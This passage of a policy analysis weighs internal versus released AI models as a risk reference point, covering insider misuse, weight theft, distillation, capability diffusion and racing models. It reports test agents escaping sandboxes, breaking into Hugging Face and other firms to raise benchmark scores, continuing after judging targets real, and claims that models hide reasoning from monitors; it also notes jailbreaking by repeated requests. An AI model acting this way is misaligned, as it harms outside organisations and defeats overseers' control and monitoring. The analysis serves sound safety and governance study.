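An employee might misuse a model because of a grievance, an ideology, or work for a foreign state. Their opportunity to do so depends on the kind of access they have. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who can write a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any request, could tell it to serve that employee's interests. They mention reports that xAI's chatbot Grok 3 was at one point instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Outsiders could notice this because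 Grok was a public product.

Vetting staff does not prevent misuse by the people in charge. Stix and colleagues consider a scenario in which a small group of company leaders uses a very capable model to gather power unnoticed, and METR doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such systems. Protection against spies is also incomplete. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company says that defending against sophisticated insiders requires more security than it has achieved.

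None of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved a malicious employee. The argument for taking the risk from malicious employees seriously is based on motive and access, not on a known case involving an advanced model.

### Theft of the weights

To steal and use a model, a thief needs a way into the developer's systems and enough computing power to run it. They can then train away its refusals and use it without monitoring. METR notes that the risk from theft, unlike the risks from internal use, doesn't end when the company stops using the model.

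Delaney and colleagues think stealing an internal model's weights is probably no easier than stealing a public model's, and possibly harder. Unless the public model is open-weight, both sets of weights are on machines the developer controls. METR adds that keeping a model secret offers some protection, since thieves may not know what is there.

The objection is right about the likelihood of theft, but the damage from a theft does depend on the strongest existing model. Someone who steals a model already on sale escapes its filters but gets abilities that others can largely buy, while a stronger, unreleased model would also give the thief abilities that defenders outside the company have never been able to study. This risk is more a reason to secure weights, or to delay training until the company can secure them, than a reason to restrict what staff do with a model.

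### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which models caused trouble outside the company during internal use or testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the mildest, which involved an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had the model compete on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on GitHub.

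The incident harmed OpenAI by making a piece of its research public. The company soon closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 during another company's test. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much more serious. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet, set up a message board to share what they found, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

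An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called only the research model "pre-release", which implies that the public already had Sol with its normal safeguards.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on other services without permission and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

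The agents seem to have attacked only to get a better test score. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they kept working. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a few declined to join.

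After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, involving three models, that led to unauthorised access at three organisations. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left a connection open. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect public versions, though they kept their safety training.

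Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four runs, it took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it continued after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The third model, an internal one for research tests, broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

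Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April but doesn't date each run, so Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may have been unreleased at the time of their incidents. By the disclosure on 30 July, customers could use Opus 4.7, but the public could use Mythos 5 only in its filtered form, Fable 5. The research model was not public.

### The most capable model or the least restricted one

Transformer observes that neither of OpenAI's incidents involved a version of a model that the public could use. This includes Sol, whose public version has safeguards that the test version lacked. But this doesn't show that the danger came from the models being the strongest in existence.

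Opus 4.7 did the most damage of the three models, although Anthropic's staff had been using a more capable one, Mythos Preview, since February. The newest of the three was the one that stopped. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they can't show that newer models behave better. But a company that watched only its strongest model would have missed the worst of these incidents.

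Capability rank is harder to judge at OpenAI. In July the company described the main model as "even more capable" than Sol, and in August as comparable to Sol in scale. Neither description shows that it was the strongest model at OpenAI, let alone in the world. OpenAI says no model planned for upcoming release was involved in the attack, so Astra, which showed early signs of critical cyber capabilities soon afterwards, apparently had no part in it.

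The best evidence that conditions matter comes from a test OpenAI built after the incident, which measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on the same kind of task. The instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. If that holds more widely, a stronger model with those protections would be more dangerous than a weaker one without them only if it were over 100 times as prone to such attacks under the same conditions. OpenAI measured this itself, on one kind of task, and the figure describes a favourable case.

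Capability still matters, because the better a model is contained, the more skill it needs to do damage. On the benchmark that led to the GitHub post, earlier OpenAI models had failed to find a way out and given up. Breaking into Hugging Face required finding previously unknown flaws. The Anthropic models, however, had an open connection and used only basic methods, so an older model was enough.

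These incidents are therefore a strong reason to pay attention to internal use but a weaker reason to take the strongest existing model as the reference point. OpenAI's new rules fit this view. Like Pachocki's proposal, they set a fixed capability threshold, and above it they restrict how staff run a model. For any model at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning during all training by trial and error and all testing that involves tools. For Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring for every use with tools.

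Any rule based on capability requires someone to find out how capable a model is, and both companies removed safeguards to learn what the model could do without them. A developer that tests its models to comply with a restraint condition therefore takes on some of this risk. Anthropic says such tests are safe only in an environment that is actually contained, and that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in.

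### How much protection internal use gives

Keeping a model internal limits who can misuse it. The users are employees, whom the company can identify, monitor and cut off. OpenAI, for example, gave a limited group access to its long-running model, noticed the model misbehaving, withdrew it, and turned the failures into new tests before restoring access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

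A small number of users can still generate a lot of activity, because one employee can start a great many agents. Monitoring also helps only where a company applies it. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

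OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, though the company made that estimate after using hindsight from the investigation to improve its methods. Anthropic's record on detection is no better. Its first incidents went unnoticed from April until the July review, and the two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed them either.

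This kind of monitoring also relies on models writing down their reasoning honestly. Unnamed sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people checking it. No published test supports the claim, but if it is right, monitoring will be least reliable for the most advanced models, which need it most.

Outsiders can't easily check how well any of this works. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and three researchers spent six days at the company, which resulted in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warning signs in May and the agents' final moves inside OpenAI's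 network. A reader's comment under the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes the investigators as saying they could not query the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, which was a sensible precaution but also kept them from testing how it behaved.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The data losses were limited, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and Anthropic found no sign that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents are good evidence about models' means and opportunity to cause harm, but they provide little evidence about the kind of motive that takeover scenarios require. Anyone who expects a disaster from internal use still has to argue that more capable models will develop such motives, or that cheating on tests can itself become disastrous as models become more skilled.

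The incidents do show that a model can harm outsiders before it is released. In Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who never boarded it. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

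Anthropic similarly said in November that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. That is restraint at the earliest of the three possible stages, before there were finished weights to steal.

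## How released capabilities spread to other users and developers

One argument for treating the strongest released model as the frontier is that many of the harms people fear from AI require a malicious user, who is more likely to be found among the public than among a developer's small, known staff. The public includes criminals, hostile governments and some would-be terrorists. Other harms, such as a flood of automated fraud, require many users. These people can use only models that a developer has released or that someone has leaked, stolen or copied. On this argument, the danger of misuse depends on how capable the strongest released model is, and it keeps growing after release as copies multiply and prices fall.

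The argument covers only misuse by outsiders. Without any outside users, a model could still sabotage its successor, or a few executives could use one to gather power. The argument also depends heavily on outsiders copying released capabilities. If they can do so easily, a release has effects long after the developer has tightened its safeguards or withdrawn the model. But holding back the release would achieve little if outsiders could build the same thing without seeing the original.

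### Channels of diffusion

On the day a model is generally released, anyone who can pay can use its capabilities, within the limits of its safeguards. The developer can still monitor requests, refuse some and close accounts, but it may not know what to look for. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) warns that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a model is widely available, including to malicious users.

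Some users get past the safeguards, for example by disguising the purpose of a request or by repeating it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on tests of V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, and the testers got round this by repeating the request a few times.

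Other developers can use a released model for their own research and engineering. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI), reports that the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its internal software. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), which covers a threat report by Anthropic, adds that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture. Rivals therefore get some of the help that the developer's own staff got from the model before its release.

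If one of these followers publishes the weights of a comparable model, the original developer's safeguards no longer matter, because monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Falling prices bring in people who could not have afforded the capability when it was new. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The gap was much smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $6.12. These are advertised prices from different sellers, so they show what a buyer saves by switching to a later open model, not how fast the price of a given capability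 falls. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, which lets users run them without a supplier.

Low prices matter for misuse because an attacker can afford to fail often. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model, which is open-weight and well behind the frontier, did this for six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 each.

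### Distillation

Distillation depends directly on release because it requires answers from the stronger model. A developer with a weaker model sends the stronger one a very large number of prompts, discards the poor replies and trains its own model to produce text similar to the rest. Replies that include the stronger model's reasoning are more useful for training than answers alone because they contain the intermediate steps. Developers of stronger models therefore hide most of the reasoning, and distillers try to recover it.

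The reported scale has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The later threat report named seven Chinese companies. According to Infobae, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at almost three million a day. Every request from Alibaba's operators included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and the company used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models.

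The American agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say it considerably shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot had announced that it would release K3's weights at the end of July. If the agencies are right, some of a new model's abilities can pass into an open-weight model in under eight weeks.

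There are reasons to be cautious about these claims. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and the numbers come from its own records. Counts of exchanges show effort but don't measure how much the student model learned. The agencies' advisory is also confused in at least one place. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of them. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

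A capability copied from another model comes without that model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this copying can be dangerous even if the stronger model never gives a harmful answer. A student model trained on many of its harmless coding replies may learn skills that also help an attacker, and the student's owner decides what it will refuse. A filter on the stronger model that blocks requests about hacking therefore only partly prevents hacking skill from spreading.

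Still, filters seem to affect which model people copy. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities, found its defences harder to break, and moved to the older Opus 4.6. For cyber capabilities, the model Z.ai could usefully copy was well below the strongest on sale.

Both companies have since strengthened their defences against copying of their models' reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time with its original safeguards, and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time with new ones. Anthropic said in October that its measures had cut the data that distillers obtain by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which would mean a developer can make copying much harder without inconveniencing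 many customers.

But distillers blocked by one developer can turn to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information that Anthropic's tighter defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose API was easier to exploit. The claim rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm it. If it is true, the spread of capabilities depends less on any one developer's defences than on the weakest defences around any model of similar ability. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers report distillation attacks to a government agency and to one another, which would at least make such a shift easier to notice.

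### Spread without any release

Capabilities also spread because training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which performance depends on the money a developer spends on computing:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training costs for language models fell similarly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

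As efficiency improves, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which each developer gets better performance for the same money. A large company therefore reaches a new capability first, and by the time an academic group or an individual can afford to train a model with that capability, the company has a stronger one.

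In the basic version of the model, no one releases anything and everyone can use only what they have trained themselves, yet the capability still spreads. This is a problem for the argument from misuse, because keeping R down only delays the spread of a dangerous capability.

How quickly capabilities spread to other developers depends on whether those developers also benefit from improvements in chips and algorithms. They can buy better chips, though the largest developers also design some of their own. Algorithms are harder to obtain because frontier companies now publish few details of their methods. Pilz and colleagues write that algorithmic improvements spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent discovery. The leaders have also raised their spending much faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

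The two effects matter for different dangers. If a model needs a fixed level of skill to help an amateur make a particular toxin, the access effect determines when that danger becomes widespread, however much better the leading model is by then. In a contest such as hacking, where defenders can use stronger models than attackers, the leader's remaining advantage may matter more. Pilz and colleagues caution that even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design.

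A lead can also disappear when a task has a ceiling, because the leaders stop improving and followers catch up. Reading handwritten digits reached such a ceiling once programs passed 99% accuracy. If a dangerous capability also has a ceiling, the strongest model in existence, the strongest released model and the best open-weight model will eventually perform equally well on it.

### How far open-weight models trail

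The best-measured part of this process is the gap between the strongest closed models on sale and the strongest open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time back to the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. A leading model met that test if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of estimates from resampled test results.

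This criterion favors open models. If an open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with, the lag grows to six months. The average score gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which is about six and a half months of progress at the rate of 15 points a year used earlier. The true lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so these estimates show no sign that open models were catching up in general ability.

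On cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of four to seven months. It gave the models 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. AISI also ran the models in simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a multi-step attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 on it up to step 11 and then stalled.

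Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap in cybersecurity seemed to be narrowing. But AISI had tested only a small set of networks, none with active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. Its comparison ended just before two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest advances in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those advances.

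CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A newer estimate from Epoch, published on 16 October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. This gives little support to the idea that the gap is vanishing, though it doesn't show that the gap AISI measured has widened, because Epoch uses its own index.

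All of these lags start from a model's release, so they leave out the time the model spent inside the company first. The lag behind the strongest existing model is longer by this internal-public gap, which has varied a lot. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, but they can document only three weeks of testing for GPT-5, so its gap was at least that long. Added to Epoch's four-month lag, these periods would put open-weight models about ten months behind the strongest existing model using GPT-4's gap, and at least four and a half months behind using GPT-5's.

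### What a delay achieves

Suppose that followers will match a model L months after its release, and that its developer considers holding it back for d months. For people who want to use the model itself, the delay is simply d. Followers who are building their own models lose less, because part of their work goes on regardless. Let p be the share of their catch-up that depends on having the released model. During the delay they advance at a fraction 1 − p of their usual pace, so when the release comes they are p × d months behind where they would have been. If they then return to their usual pace, diffusion is late by:

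p × d months

With a delay of four months and p = 0.5, that is two months. The formula holds as long as followers don't catch up before the release. If the developer never releases the model, followers still catch up at the slower pace, after L ÷ (1 − p) months. The table shows both cases for L = 4, Epoch's estimate of the lag.

| Share of catch-up that depends on release (p) | Months gained by a four-month delay | Months gained by never releasing |
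|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | followers never catch up |

A short delay has some benefit whenever p is above zero, but the case for withholding a model permanently is much more sensitive to p. When p is 0.25, a developer that gives up all revenue from its best model gains about six weeks.

Nobody knows what p is. Measuring it would require comparing how fast the same followers advance with and without access to the released model, and no such comparison exists. The followers know how much of their progress comes from distillation, but they have strong reasons not to disclose it. The American agencies' description of distillation as the "critical core" of Chinese development implies a high value, but efficiency improves everywhere and other researchers often find the same methods, which implies a lower one. The value probably also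 differs by subject, since distillation transfers a skill only if the student model can learn it from text that the teacher model will produce.

Anthropic's new safeguards might have served as a test of p. If followers had slowed down sharply after losing most of Claude's reasoning, p would have looked high. But if DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's model, a lack of slowdown would not show that p is low.

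Substitutes also limit any one developer's control over d. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would withhold Mythos Preview, and OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available through its API on 23 April. In its July comparison, AISI names both as large jumps in cyber capability but doesn't rank them. If they were close, withholding Mythos Preview delayed outsiders from using, and trying to copy, a similar model by little more than two weeks.

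### Weak points in the argument from misuse

Theft can spread a model's capabilities without a release. Someone who steals an internal model's weights can misuse or publish them while R, as measured by what developers sell, stays the same. A leak onto the internet would raise R in practice even though the developer never decided to release the model.

General capability can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3. Specialised biological tools like this could help a weapons programme, but neither E nor R would reflect them.

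If filters like those on Fable 5 work and distillation fails, a developer can release a very strong model and add little to the danger of misuse. If the filters stop ordinary users but not distillers, the release looks safe at first and becomes dangerous some months later, when an unfiltered copy appears. The improvement in defences since September favours releasing with safeguards, though the companies that report it also profit from releases.

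Wide access also has security benefits. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week.

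In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland says he thinks delaying release reduces the danger from misuse in the near term. He finds the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, because gradual releases teach people what models can do and let more defenders prepare. Over longer periods, he thinks delay is probably harmful, though he isn't sure. He also considers the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models quite low, so he sees only a small near-term benefit from delay at present. Someone who thinks that risk is higher could accept the rest of his reasoning and still favour a delay.

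The strongest released model (R) follows the strongest model in existence (E), and this is the hardest fact for a view based only on R to account for. Every released model was an internal model first, so a developer that trains something stronger today is preparing capabilities that outsiders may have next year. R is the better measure of what hostile outsiders can do now, while E gives an early indication of what they will be able to do later. A rule on release can delay that danger until the developer breaks the rule or other developers reach the same capability on their own. A rule on training stops the developer from creating the capability, although another developer still may.

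The connection between E and R could weaken. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. Anthropic already intends to keep Model 2 internal. Outsiders can't query or distil it, so it could contribute to misuse only through theft or through the later models it helps build.

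## Which frontier rival developers respond to

Another argument for using the strongest released model as the frontier concerns competition. A developer that launches a better model takes customers from its rivals, shows investors what their money could buy, and makes governments worry about falling behind. This gives all of them a reason to speed up. A model that nobody outside the company has seen would have none of these effects. On this view, a developer that wants to avoid feeding a race can train whatever it likes, as long as it doesn't release anything better than what is already public.

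Rival developers respond to what they believe about the strongest existing model, and releases are only one source of that belief. They don't react to a model they know nothing about, but they often know or suspect a good deal about models that a company hasn't released. They read its announcements and any leaks, notice whom it hires, and study the results it publishes.

Let B be a developer's estimate of the strongest model any competitor has. The best public model sets a minimum for B, because anyone can test it, and the developer adds a guess about what competitors are holding back. If the best public model scores 100 and the developer assumes a hidden lead of 10 points, B is 110. If the hidden model actually scores 120, the developer feels less pressure than it would if it knew the truth, and if there is no hidden model, it feels more. The leading companies all use their models internally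 before release and can assume that their competitors do too, so withholding a model probably lowers B by less than it lowers R.

### What racing teams know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

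A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper then works out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, for three states of knowledge:

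- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = µ ÷ (en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
- If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It can afford to be careful when it is far ahead, but not when the race is close.

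In each case s stops at 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with e = 1 and µ = 2 | Risk of disaster with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in the model, but a developer that tests its own models can't be in it. The realistic choice is between the other two rows, with secrecy about internal models resembling the second and full disclosure the third. Secrecy is safer when the teams are hostile and skill decides the race, while disclosure is safer when they are less hostile and cutting corners helps a lot.

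Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. They model two states, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, then:

P(i wins) = exp(m × kᵢ) ÷ [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

The parameter m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50.

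In this model, revealing capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less, but leads states that are close to cut back on safety. Disclosure is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, which means above m = 6 in the case the paper plots. At lower decisiveness, a narrow lead no longer guarantees victory, so states have less to gain from sacrificing safety to get one. This matters most to states that know they are close.

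Whether secrecy about internal models makes a race safer depends partly on how decisive a small lead in AI is. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched new models within nine days of one another, and none had won a final victory, which suggests that small leads are not very decisive. But if AI research becomes self-sustaining, a lead of a few months could settle the race, and publicising that the race is close would be riskier.

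Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower gave the American programme low priority. He raised its priority after the launch of Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons without testing them publicly, and its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got, didn't race to match it.

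Both cases fit the view that visible achievements start races, but the "missile gap" does not. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about production. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. These examples were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they show that each pattern can occur, but not how common it is.

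A developer's beliefs about its own position matter too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also took into account their opponent's last move. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical analysis, predicts that if competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

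### Restraint when rivals can't see each other's models

In these two models of information, competitors choose their safety level once. Real developers can watch each other and adjust, so they can reward restraint. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

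Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that keep adjusting how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. Whenever the best deployed model is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety research does.

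In one version, a model stays hidden for a period L before its developer deploys it. Only deployed models earn profits or create risk, so the model takes for granted much of what supporters of R believe. Hidden models still make restraint harder. A firm that breaks a shared policy of pacing can race for the whole of L before its rival notices, and by then it has a lead of:

L × (1 − g)

With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, that is three months of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is stable only if the lag L is below a certain limit. If the risk is low enough, firms race however short the lag is, and if it is high enough, pacing can be stable at any lag.

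Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, but teams in that earlier model cannot respond to a rival's restraint, so they learn only how close the race is.

Transparency doesn't always help, even when firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm can permanently stop developing but may doubt that its rival is rational enough to follow. If detecting a stop takes long enough, both firms may race forever. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

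### Google's reaction to ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a comparable system, LaMDA, which it had presented in May 2021 but opened only to limited testing. Anthropic also had an unreleased chatbot. In December, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to respond. Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and began opening it to the public on 21 March.

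Google's response to ChatGPT is the best evidence that releasing a model can start a race when its existence has not. Google knew from its own work that such systems were possible, and OpenAI was already using a stronger model, GPT-4, internally, but Google became alarmed only after the weaker model's public release. The timing and the reporting from inside the company make it unusually clear that this release led Google to release its own chatbot quickly. The effect on what Google trained is harder to establish. Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023, but it might have done so anyway.

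But the case is also awkward for R. ChatGPT was based on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, and programmers could already use similar models through the company's API, so the launch raised the capability of the strongest released model very little, if at all. But the product was free and simple, attracted a huge audience, and seemed to threaten Google's search business. A rule against releasing anything stronger than the best public model would probably have allowed ChatGPT.

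### The leak about Claude Mythos

In late March 2026, a configuration error at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and very expensive to run. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change". Rivals could now considerably raise their estimate of how capable Anthropic's best model was, although the strongest released model hadn't changed.

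Learning that a capability is possible can help others build it, but there is no clear sign of how rivals used the leaked information. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about four weeks after the leak. The Decoder reported at the time of the leak that OpenAI had already finished pretraining its next major model, code-named "Spud". The leak therefore can't have caused OpenAI to start that model, though it might have affected how quickly OpenAI finished and launched it. Anthropic's official announcement on 7 April makes the leak's effect even harder to isolate.

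### Results from unreleased models

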